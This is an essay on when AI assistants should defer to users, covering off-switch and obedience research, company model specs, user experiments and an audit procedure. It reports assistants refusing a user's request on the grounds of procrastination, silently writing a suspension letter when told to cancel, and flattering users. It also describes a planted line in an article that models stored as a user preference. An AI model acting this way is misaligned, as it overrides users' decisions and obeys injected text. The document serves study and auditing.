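Deferring to a user who never errs is worth £28, compared with £16 for ignoring the user. The two are equal at an error rate of 0.3, and above that ignoring the user is better. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as they are here, the assistant defers only while it believes the user is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is. If it becomes 95% sure that the user won't need the money, it defers only if the user's error rate is below 0.05.

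*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general result about when a robot should defer to a human. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human stop it. If the human always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, the robot never does better by bypassing the human, because it learns from being stopped that the action was bad. But a robot that is certain of what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs. The more certain the robot is, and the more errors it expects from the human, the less reason it has to defer.

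This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car's goal is clear and the toddler can't judge how it is driving. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

An assistant that fits a decision model to a user moves towards treating adults like the toddler. As it observes more choices, it becomes more certain about what the user wants and may attribute more biases to the user. Both changes make it defer less, even if nobody programmed it to be overbearing.

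The error rate also depends on what the assistant assumes the user wants, since choices alone can't show which of them were mistakes. The market trader with a λ of 2.25 refuses the Sunday pitch 65% of the time. If the assistant assumes that the trader's only goal is money, refusing is the error, and the error rate is 65%. If it treats the dislike of losses as a preference, accepting is the error, and the rate is 35%. The trader's behavior is the same in both cases, but the assistant has much less reason to listen to the trader under the first assumption.

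Adding w helps up to a point. If deciding without the user counts as a £10 loss, moving the savings unasked is worth only £6, and the assistant defers until the error rate reaches 0.55. But if the model attributes enough bias to the user, the estimated error rate will still exceed any fixed limit of this kind.

### Obedience when the model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined what people gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys. In their simulations, a human repeatedly ordered a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action had ten features. The human valued some features more than others, but did not always order the action that suited them best. One kind of robot followed every order. Another estimated the human's preferences from the orders, then took the best action according to that estimate.

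With a correct model of the human, the robot that uses all the evidence optimally does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. The gain is eventually larger for humans who make more errors, but it takes longer to appear because their orders are poorer evidence. In the long run, the robot obeys an order only when that order is the best one. For a developer, this is the strongest case for letting an assistant overrule its user, because an assistant that always obeys is limited by the user's own judgement.

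The gain can turn into a loss when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a user keeps ordering from their sister's grocery shop, which is more expensive and slower than the others and has less choice, and the assistant compares grocers only by price, delivery time and range. No weighting of those three features makes the sister's shop the best, so an assistant that acts on its estimate will refuse every order. The repeated orders will also look like evidence that the user shops badly. In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and people could be better off with a robot that always obeyed.

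The opposite error, including irrelevant features in the robot's model, did little harm. The robot obeyed more than it needed to at first but still reached the full gain in the end. So developers should prefer a model that allows for too many reasons over one that allows for too few. It would be useful to include "some other reason I haven't thought of" among those reasons.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to check its own model. It obeys the first ten orders and, for each, works out whether a model fitted to that order alone would have recommended the same action. With their fitting method, the recommendation should nearly always match the order, because some set of preferences makes almost any sensible order the best one. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. An assistant could do the same for groceries, and it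 would soon notice the sister's shop. The check wouldn't catch a reason that looks like a stronger taste for something already in the model, as when a user buys the cheapest food because they are saving for a funeral.

The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders but for now should "err on the side of obedience". That advice still holds for an assistant in 2026, because nobody has a complete list of what a person cares about.

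### Keeping the uncertainty in the model

The robots in these studies keep an estimate of their own uncertainty. Many real systems instead store a single best guess, such as a note that the user dislikes risk. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, studied how this affects deference. In their model, a human first sends the assistant a set of preferences between options. The assistant uses these to estimate how much the human values each option, and then implements a new option, does nothing, or lets the human decide.

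| | The assistant has no uncertainty | The assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The human never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| The human sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the human's knowledge outweighs their errors |

Since every real user sometimes errs, an assistant without uncertainty would never have a reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 simulations, giving the assistant 30 noisy preferences in each. The version that kept only its best guess never deferred. Three versions that kept a range of possible values deferred in some cases and differed little from one another, so even a rough account of the uncertainty was much better than none.

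This improves on the earlier *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reached a similar result by assuming that an irrational human always picks the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues consider that unrealistic, and in their model people choose wrongly mainly when two options are almost equally good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the central result first appeared, leaves open what happens when the human and the AI interact repeatedly, as any user and assistant do.

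When sending a message carries a penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty doesn't defer even to a human who never makes mistakes, because it expects to learn nothing from the answer. The developer's interests can distort this penalty. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the assistant proposes whatever the human is most likely to accept, whether or not it is the best option. This produces many messages, so a company that charges by use has a reason to make its assistant ask too often, while one that earns a commission on each purchase has a reason to make it ask too rarely.

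People who can't rank two options, such as two careers, may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday. An assistant that assumes everyone has a complete ranking will treat the change as an error, and so will have less reason to defer on the choices it should leave to the user. Benavoli and colleagues show that the problem comes from forcing people to pick one of two answers, which is also how companies usually collect the preferences they train language models on. The remedy is to let people say they can't choose, and to keep more than one measure of value for each option.

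An assistant must be uncertain to defer to a fallible user, but uncertainty isn't sufficient, because an uncertain assistant can still think the user more error-prone than itself. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them. One could treat a user's refusal the same way by making w infinite once the user has said no. The assistant could still cancel a subscription without asking in some cases, but never one that the user had told it to keep. It would then respect some refusals that the user later regrets, which seems acceptable because its estimate of the user's error rate depends partly on its developers' assumptions.

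### Making a wrong guess cheaper

A developer can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess instead of trying to guess better. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposes a test for laws called asymmetric paternalism. A measure passes if it greatly helps people who make errors and does little or no harm to everyone else. The test responds to a problem with paternalist laws that *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) illustrates with a rule that every new car must have airbags. Legislators can't write a different rule for each buyer, so the rule also binds people who would be better off spending the money on a trip.

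An assistant can treat each person differently, but it will sometimes misclassify someone, so the test is still useful. Take the 100 uninsured tradespeople again, 30 of them procrastinators and 70 with good reasons to go without. Suppose the £300 cover is worth £350 to each of the 30 and £200 to each of the 70. A reminder takes £1 worth of each person's attention and prompts half of the 30 to buy. Cancelling an unwanted policy takes £10 worth of trouble.

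| Intervention | Benefit to the 30 | Cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder | £750 | £100 | +£650 |
| Automatic purchase, and all 70 cancel | £1,500 | £700 | +£800 |
| Automatic purchase, and 10 of the 70 miss the notice | £1,500 | £1,600 | −£100 |
| Automatic purchase with no right to cancel | £1,500 | £7,000 | −£5,500 |

The automatic purchase does best only if almost everyone who doesn't want it remembers to cancel. If two of those 70 people forget, the reminder does better. The reminder also doesn't require anyone to know who is in which group. Even if the developer is completely wrong about who is making a mistake, it still costs each person £1.

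Reversible steps reduce L. Instead of cancelling the streaming service, the assistant could pause it for a month, which we can assume saves the same £20. A user who wanted the service could then resume it at the old price, with annoyance worth perhaps £6. With p at 0.9, pausing without asking is worth 18 − 0.1 × 6 = £17.40, more than the £15 from asking.

That calculation assumes the user will notice the message. If the pause turns into a cancellation after a month, a user who wanted the service but missed the message still loses £60. Asking is then better unless users who want the service have at least a 56% chance of noticing in time. A user who puts things off may miss the message, as the plumber might. Undoing an action also restores the money but not the chance to have decided first, so w stays in the calculation.

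Often the best reversible step is to do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a meeting was for, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure, and that unwanted help be easy to dismiss. LookOut's animated assistant disappeared if the user said "go away" or didn't reply for a while. An assistant that is unsure about the subscription could fill in the cancellation form and leave it unsent.

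### A model the user can read and correct

These safeguards deal with one decision at a time, but if the user can read and correct the fitted model, one correction improves every later decision that depends on it. For the market trader, a useful entry might read: "Treats a £100 loss as if it were £225. Based on three Sunday bookings in May. Affects which pitches appear first." The trader could then change the figure, delete the entry or stop the assistant from estimating attitudes to risk at all. An entry that read only "cautious with money" would be harder to dispute, because the trader couldn't see what it affected.

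In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) discuss the trade-offs for robots, and most of what they say applies to software. They distinguish customisation, where users choose the settings, from personalisation, where the system infers them. Customisation is more transparent, but it takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, skill or confidence to adjust settings. As a compromise, the system can make inferences and ask the user to guide or confirm them at important points. This protects the user's autonomy and reduces the risk of bias. But it slows the system down, users can give contradictory feedback, and it isn't clear whether they stay interested for long.

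For a fitted model, the compromise works best if the assistant asks about an entry only when that entry is about to affect what the assistant does. The trader has no reason to check their λ on an ordinary evening, but has a good reason when the assistant is about to leave a profitable pitch off the list because of it.

The assistant also has to accept corrections. Suppose the trader changes the entry to say that a £100 loss counts as just £100. The assistant should then use that figure when it acts on the trader's behalf, even if it still predicts that the trader will refuse. If it instead treated the correction as one more noisy observation and averaged it with the three bookings to get £170, the trader would reasonably feel ignored. If the correction and the prediction keep diverging, the assistant can point that out and ask the trader about it.

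Users can also set the thresholds. Horvitz let LookOut's users enter either the values of the different outcomes or the probabilities at which the program would ask and at which it would act. Few people know whether they want a threshold of 0.95, but most could say how many wrong cancellations in 20 they would accept.

### Choosing the form of help

Besides acting or asking, an assistant can give a recommendation, explain the considerations without recommending anything, or say nothing until the user wants help. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the choice among these as something a program can learn. The researchers considered both how accurate people's decisions are now and how accurate they are later without help, two aims that can conflict. They expected the kind of help that best promotes learning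 to depend on a person's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking hard.

AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* summarises two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, in which the same Harvard group, led by Zana Buçinca, later tested such a system. Participants chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. For each decision, the system used the person's skill, their need for cognition and the AI's confidence to choose whether to give a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. In both experiments, people made more accurate decisions with the version trained for accuracy than with one that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

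This is good evidence that the most useful form of help varies, and that less help can produce better decisions. But each patient had a best programme, so the researchers could score every answer and train the system on those scores. Nobody can score the electricity customer's choice of tariff that way. Choosing the system's aim also means choosing what kind of help the user gets. A system trained to promote learning may withhold an answer from someone who would rather just have it. Withholding the answer respects the wishes of a student who asked for that kind of help, but it is paternalistic if a developer decided that people ought to think more, even though the system never makes a decision for anyone.

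### When questions get in the way

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) studied chatbots that deliberately make their users do more. They asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six restricted versions of it, and with no AI. One version answered only with questions. Others required a prompt of at least 20 words, asked users to draft their own answer first, gave one sentence at a time, or hid the reply unless the user held down four keys or kept resetting a timer.

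All six restrictions made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own, but they also meant more work. With the chatbot that only asked questions, the average sense of ownership rose from 2.00 to 4.25 on a five-point scale, and scores for remembering what they had written rose from 0.38 to 0.78 out of 1. But the task took about six minutes instead of three. On average, every restricted version took longer than writing without AI.

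The same restriction helped some people and obstructed others. One participant found the questions "pretty helpful" for working out what to think. Another already knew what they wanted to argue and needed facts to support it, so the questions only delayed them. When participants described the chatbot they would like, many wanted to switch such restrictions on and off. With 24 people and paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, the study can't show which restrictions work best, but it does show that c, the cost of a question, depends on the person and on how far they have got with the task.

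Some participants also found ways around the restrictions. One reached the minimum length by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. People can evade an assistant's questions even more easily, by approving everything without reading it. Suppose a user approves automatically a share a of the time. A bad action then gets through with probability (1 − p)a, so

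Value of asking = pG − (1 − p)aL − c

For the streaming subscription this comes to 15 − 6a. At a = 0.5 it is £12, the same as acting without asking, so a user who approves more than half of the questions automatically would be better off if the assistant just cancelled. An automatic click also does little to reduce w, since the user hasn't really made the decision.

An assistant that asks about everything out of respect for its user may teach them to stop reading its questions. It can avoid this by asking one question that covers many cases, such as whether it may pause any subscription under £25 that the user hasn't opened for three months, as long as it tells them each time. The user has a reason to think about that question because the answer will apply for a long time. If they say no, the assistant can go back to asking about each subscription.

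## Checking a deployed assistant

Outsiders can't see the fitted model inside a commercial assistant, but they can compare what the assistant does with what its developer says it should do. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave that cover paternalism.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

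In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that takes instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, is least useful when the user hasn't foreseen the circumstances. It also warns against the opposite failure, where a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". This second warning is very close to Shiffrin's definition of paternalism.

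OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to new information, overlooked consequences, or more time to think. A model can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as "a decision the user has already made". A reflective preference is therefore only evidence until the user adopts it. If the plumber's assistant predicted that the plumber would buy insurance after ten minutes' thought, it could say so, but it couldn't buy the policy because of that prediction.

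One of OpenAI's examples resembles the plumber's instruction to buy cover on 1 March. A user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), OpenAI counts both ordering the cake without comment and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding. That is sensible, but the case is easy because the question barely inconveniences the user. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of the examples it adds have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder case would be a user who says "deliberate exception" every evening for a month.

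The new version also has a section on memory and other context, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes. A model should not use a memory merely because it has one. It should not turn a one-time request into a standing preference, and it should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be serious, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a supplier's bank details change. Users who ask how the model used their information should get a complete and accurate answer.

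Under another of these rules, an inferred preference never outweighs an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. An agent that had recorded a λ of 2 for a customer couldn't ignore that customer's request to see variable tariffs. The rule doesn't help a customer who only asked for cheaper electricity, because no instruction conflicts with the inference. The agent would have to decide for itself whether leaving out every variable tariff is important enough to mention.

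Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing as part of being helpful, while respecting their right to make decisions within their own purview. The constitution describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally favour their autonomy.

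Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the new Spec has widened the gap. The two companies often want the same behaviour. If a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to learn, OpenAI's models should briefly explain the conflict and let the user choose, without lecturing. But Anthropic gives Claude more reason to form its own view of what is good for a user. OpenAI's rule about predicted decisions is easier to check from outside, because an auditor can look for cases where a model acted on a choice nobody had made.

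OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a general reason for ranking instructions this way. OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, so it wants its models to follow the ranking even when some people would disagree with the result.

Both companies ask their models to consider what a user would think on reflection, which the models have to estimate. Neither document specifies how sure a model must be before it mentions a pattern, or how often it may mention the pattern again. An assistant could therefore arguably follow either document whether it told the plumber about the three missed Januaries or kept quiet. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

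### Preferences the user never expressed

The rest of Cahyono's experiment provides the clearest evidence that memory can lead an assistant to decide for its user. In one condition, the user asked a model to summarise a news article that contained one planted line addressed to AI assistants. The model then wrote notes about the user and later answered an unrelated question with those notes in memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the planted line as the user's preference every time. A typical note recorded that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings.

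On the 20 questions that depended on the user's priorities, Cahyono counted how often a model picked an option without setting out the trade-off.

| Model | Neutral memory | After the planted line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | at most 3% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | at most 3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | at most 3% | 0% |

Across all 100 questions, Gemini's median answer fell from 482 words to four. A four-word answer can't set out a trade-off, so much of this effect may come from extreme brevity rather than any inference about what the user wants. Whatever the cause, the user gets a decision without the options behind it. The answers could also be dangerous. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator in the rain, the answer was "Under an eave or awning", with no warning about carbon monoxide.

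Models can make a similar error without any planted text. In 45% of the control episodes, where the article contained no such text, GLM wrote a note that the user liked brevity, apparently because the user had asked for a two-line summary. OpenAI tells its own models not to treat a single request as a standing preference in this way.

Cahyono also tested two remedies, this time with a user whose memory profile described them as anxious and fond of short answers, and who asked the model to keep things simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out anything important and to admit when details were missing. It made the models much more open about gaps, but Gemini still missed a critical item in 58% of answers, compared with 68% before. In the second, before seeing the profile, the model listed the points the user must know, and it wrote the answer afterward. This restored more of the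 missing content in four of the five models. It also reduced the share of answers that decided for the user from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 40% to 0% for Haiku, although each figure comes from only 20 answers.

Developers could also apply the second remedy to a fitted model by having the assistant work out which tariffs are worth considering before it looks at the customer's λ, and then use λ to decide what to explain first. The experiment can't show how often this happens in commercial products, because Cahyono wrote the memory directly into the models' instructions instead of using the companies' own memory systems.

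### When history overrides an instruction

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studies assistants that let their accumulated picture of a user override the user's current request without permission. Yang calls this relational schema lock-in.

Yang first collected 118 public reports of assistants that drew on a user's history or interfered with a request. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and described it as a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had tried that day, noted that the user had announced several "final" attempts before, called this procrastination and declined to help. The user may have been procrastinating, but had asked for a prompt. Yang searched for complaints of this kind, so the reports show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

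In a second study, Yang gave six models the same kinds of history and then a conflicting instruction. The models generally kept the position they had formed earlier. Some openly resisted the task, while others completed it but changed the content.

The third study tested how these two responses affect people by instructing 360 participants to cancel something. When the AI wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead, 75.0% of participants sent it. Eleven of those who sent it said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. The others may have come to prefer a suspension, or may have adjusted their account to fit what they had done. When the AI openly resisted, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched their request.

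Pausing a subscription makes sense when an assistant is unsure what the user wants. But if the user has asked it to cancel, pausing replaces their decision with a milder one, and the user may not notice until the payments resume. A developer who measured only task completion would find almost nothing wrong with the substituted letter, and would conclude that the assistant that objected openly was worse.

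### Bending advice towards the user

Sycophancy is the opposite of lock-in, in which an assistant gives too much weight to who its users have been. A sycophantic assistant flatters users and gives too much weight to what they seem to want at the moment. The two failures need separate tests, because a developer could reduce one by making the other worse.

Many researchers fear that sycophantic advice pushes people further the way they were already leaning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 decision tasks, including dividing money between investments, giving to a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Each person faced ten tasks. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot first, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

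The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet after talking to it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the reverse. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap in arguments rose to 59 points and the convergence weakened, but choices were still not measurably further apart than without AI.

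Conlon and Schwardmann think people extract the useful information from the advice and allow for the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. The effect was stronger among people who used AI at least weekly.

This is good news about sycophancy, but convergence isn't always an improvement. Convergence was about as strong on questions of taste as on questions with a correct answer. If the market trader and a much bolder friend both ask how to invest their savings, they may end up with more similar portfolios than they would have chosen alone, although they had good reasons to differ. The participants felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but someone who had followed the advice against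 their own taste could feel that way too.

The explanation also depends on people expecting the slant. In this experiment they had just stated their leaning, so they could guess why the chatbot agreed with them. An assistant with a fitted model could use old purchases to infer a leaning the user had never mentioned and slant its advice to match, which would make the slant harder to allow for. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's instructions, users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

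The evidence on whether people want more sycophancy is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants had rated more sycophantic conversations higher. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary models already flatter people about as much as people like, which would explain both results. They also gave their tasks to 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

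### Users who hand over the decision

So far the assistant has taken over the decision, but users also give decisions away. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website, using software that kept the researchers from reading them directly. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The last two categories cover people who let the assistant judge a moral question for them or make a decision that depends on their values.

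Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 cases in every 100 million conversations. The rates were considerably higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the assistant's messages almost unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

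These figures measure risk, since the researchers could rarely see what people did next. An adult may sensibly leave a decision to someone else, so the researchers treat deference as a problem only if it leads to false beliefs, values that aren't the person's own, or actions the person wouldn't stand by.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This may show that people like being told what to do, or that ratings given on the spot miss later regret. Either way, a developer can't use high ratings as evidence that an assistant respects its users' judgement. The share of risky conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, and the people who chose to give ratings may have changed.

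More recently, *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes asking an assistant to settle a personal question, such as whether to leave a job, from asking for help in thinking it through. The count was cautious, so asking for "a good place to start" did not count as handing over the decision. In 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their own histories, the share of subjective personal questions that asked the assistant to settle the matter grew over time. In public collections of conversations, only some kinds of these requests increased.

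Fifty-two volunteers can't represent all users, and their prompts don't show whether anyone followed the advice. But the volunteers had underestimated how often they handed over decisions, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the count. The researchers also examined an earlier study of 1,015 people and found that those who had talked to sycophantic or biased models asked for this kind of verdict more often.

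A user who asks "should I quit my job?" has invited a judgement, so giving one isn't paternalistic in the way that buying the plumber's insurance would be. The donors' regret suggests that an assistant should still show what its verdict depends on. It could say that quitting makes sense if the user could live on savings for six months, and let the user judge whether that's possible.

### The same request with and without a profile

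A developer, a regulator or a determined customer could check for most of these problems. They could start with perhaps 30 requests whose best answer depends on the user's priorities, and send each one several times, changing only the information in memory. For the electricity customer, the versions of memory might look like this.

| What the assistant remembers or is told | What a different answer would suggest |
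|---|---|
| Nothing | This is the baseline |
| Three irrelevant facts, such as the make of a camera | Having any memory at all changes the advice |
| The customer has refused three gambles with a positive average gain | The assistant infers an attitude to risk |
| The customer has no savings and pays rent on the 1st | The assistant takes account of a real constraint |
| The three refusals, plus a request to see variable tariffs | The history may be overriding the instruction |

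Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single pair of answers proves little. Suppose an assistant recommends the fixed tariff in 10 of 20 attempts without the refusals in memory and in 15 of 20 with them. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29, so it could easily be due to chance. With 50 out of 100 and 75 out of 100, the margin shrinks to about 13 points and the effect is clear. In one report in Yang's collection, an engineering student found that an assistant refused a request when they were logged in and answered it in detail when they weren't. The difference might have been due to their history or to luck.

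The assistant fails if irrelevant facts change its advice, if it follows the customer's history over an explicit request, or if it uses the profile to choose for the customer without explaining the trade-off. An auditor can test for sycophancy in the same way by having the customer favour first one tariff and then the other. The assistant is sycophantic if it mostly argues for whichever tariff the customer favours.

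But answers can differ for good reason, as a customer with no savings should probably hear more about the worst year. An assistant could also give every customer the same answer and still fail to respect them, for example by pushing them all towards the fixed tariff. On a consumer product, the auditor should take the baseline from a new account, because users can't see everything an existing account has stored.

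### Counting what the assistant leaves out

Before running the test, the auditor should list the options and facts a good answer would contain. Two people, or two models that aren't told which profile was in use, then mark each item as present, vague or missing, and note whether the answer includes a statement that something was left out.

Suppose the market has 12 fixed tariffs and 8 variable ones. Without a profile, the assistant usually shows five tariffs, two of them variable. With the three refusals in memory, it shows five fixed tariffs and doesn't mention the variable ones. That is a failure even if the customer would have chosen a fixed tariff. It would be much better to show the five fixed tariffs with a line saying "I left out variable tariffs because you have turned down similar risks", because the customer could then ask to see them.

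For an agent that searches before reporting back, the auditor also needs the record of what the agent found and discarded. The final answer can't show whether the agent rejected the variable tariffs or never found them.

The count depends on the auditor's list, so it can miss an option nobody thought of and penalise an assistant for leaving out one that hardly matters. Judges also disagree, as in Cahyono's experiment, where the two judging models gave the same verdict on 82% of critical items. An assistant can also include every option but describe one so unattractively that few people would pick it, and the count won't detect this.

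### Asking what the assistant inferred

After each answer, the auditor asks the assistant whether any information or guess about the user affected that answer. The auditor already knows what the memory contained and, from the first check, whether it affected the answer.

An assistant fails if it denies using an inference that changed its advice, or if it presents the inference as something the user said. "You told me you dislike risk" is false if the customer only turned down three offers. The auditor should also ask the assistant to explain its advice when its memory is empty. If it then describes how the customer's cautious nature shaped the answer, it is making that explanation up, and the auditor should put little trust in its other explanations, even when they sound correct.

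Even if the assistant's explanations consistently match the measured effect of its inferences, they may not describe how the model actually reached its answers. Accurate explanations also show only that a user who asks can find out, and people rarely ask about an influence they don't suspect. The auditor should therefore record separately how often the assistant mentions the inference without being asked.

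### Correcting the inference

Next, the auditor changes the entry, for example to say that the customer treats a £100 loss as just £100, and resends the original request in a new conversation. The auditor should compare the results with those for an account that never had the entry. Suppose the assistant recommended the fixed tariff 80% of the time before the correction, and recommends it 50% of the time for the account without the entry. After the correction, the rate should fall to about 50%. If it falls only to 75%, the customer can edit the entry but has very little control over the advice.

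The correction should also last. An assistant that builds its notes in the background may reread the same three refusals and again infer that the user is cautious, so the auditor should repeat the request after a week of ordinary use. A request on a related subject, such as insurance, would show whether the old estimate still affects other advice.

Users sometimes correct the assistant by giving it an instruction, as when a customer who has always kept their contracts tells it to cancel one. The auditor should read the letter or form the assistant produces. If the assistant has requested a pause instead of a cancellation, it has failed, even if the task went smoothly.

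A successful correction shows only that the old information no longer affects the requests in the test. The company may not have deleted it. The check also can't show that the customer's correction was accurate, since they may still hate losing £100.

### Splitting the results by group

An average can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose an assistant decides for the user in 5% of its answers. The rate could be 3% for nine users in ten and 23% for the rest, who might be people described in its notes as anxious or bad with numbers. Studies that Cahyono cites found that models gave less complete answers to people who seemed to have little education or health knowledge, or who weren't native speakers. These users may also be less likely to notice that something is missing.

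The auditor can repeat all the earlier checks with profiles that differ only in age, education, first language, income or experience with AI. Profiles of people with unusual tastes are also worth including. The assistant fails if it leaves out more options for one group, or makes more decisions for them, when nothing in the request justifies the difference.

This takes a lot of data. With 100 answers from each group, a gap between 3% and 23% is clear, but with 20 from each it could still be due to chance. An auditor who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm on average, so any gap needs a second test on new requests. Equal results don't rule out paternalism, because an assistant could overrule every group equally often.

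Another weakness of invented profiles is that they only show how an assistant responds to a label such as "left school at 16". Real people who left school at 16 may word their questions differently and get different answers as a result. An auditor could ask real users to donate their conversations, as Cheng and colleagues did, but those users will have asked different questions from one another, which makes it much harder to tell whether the profile caused the answers they got.
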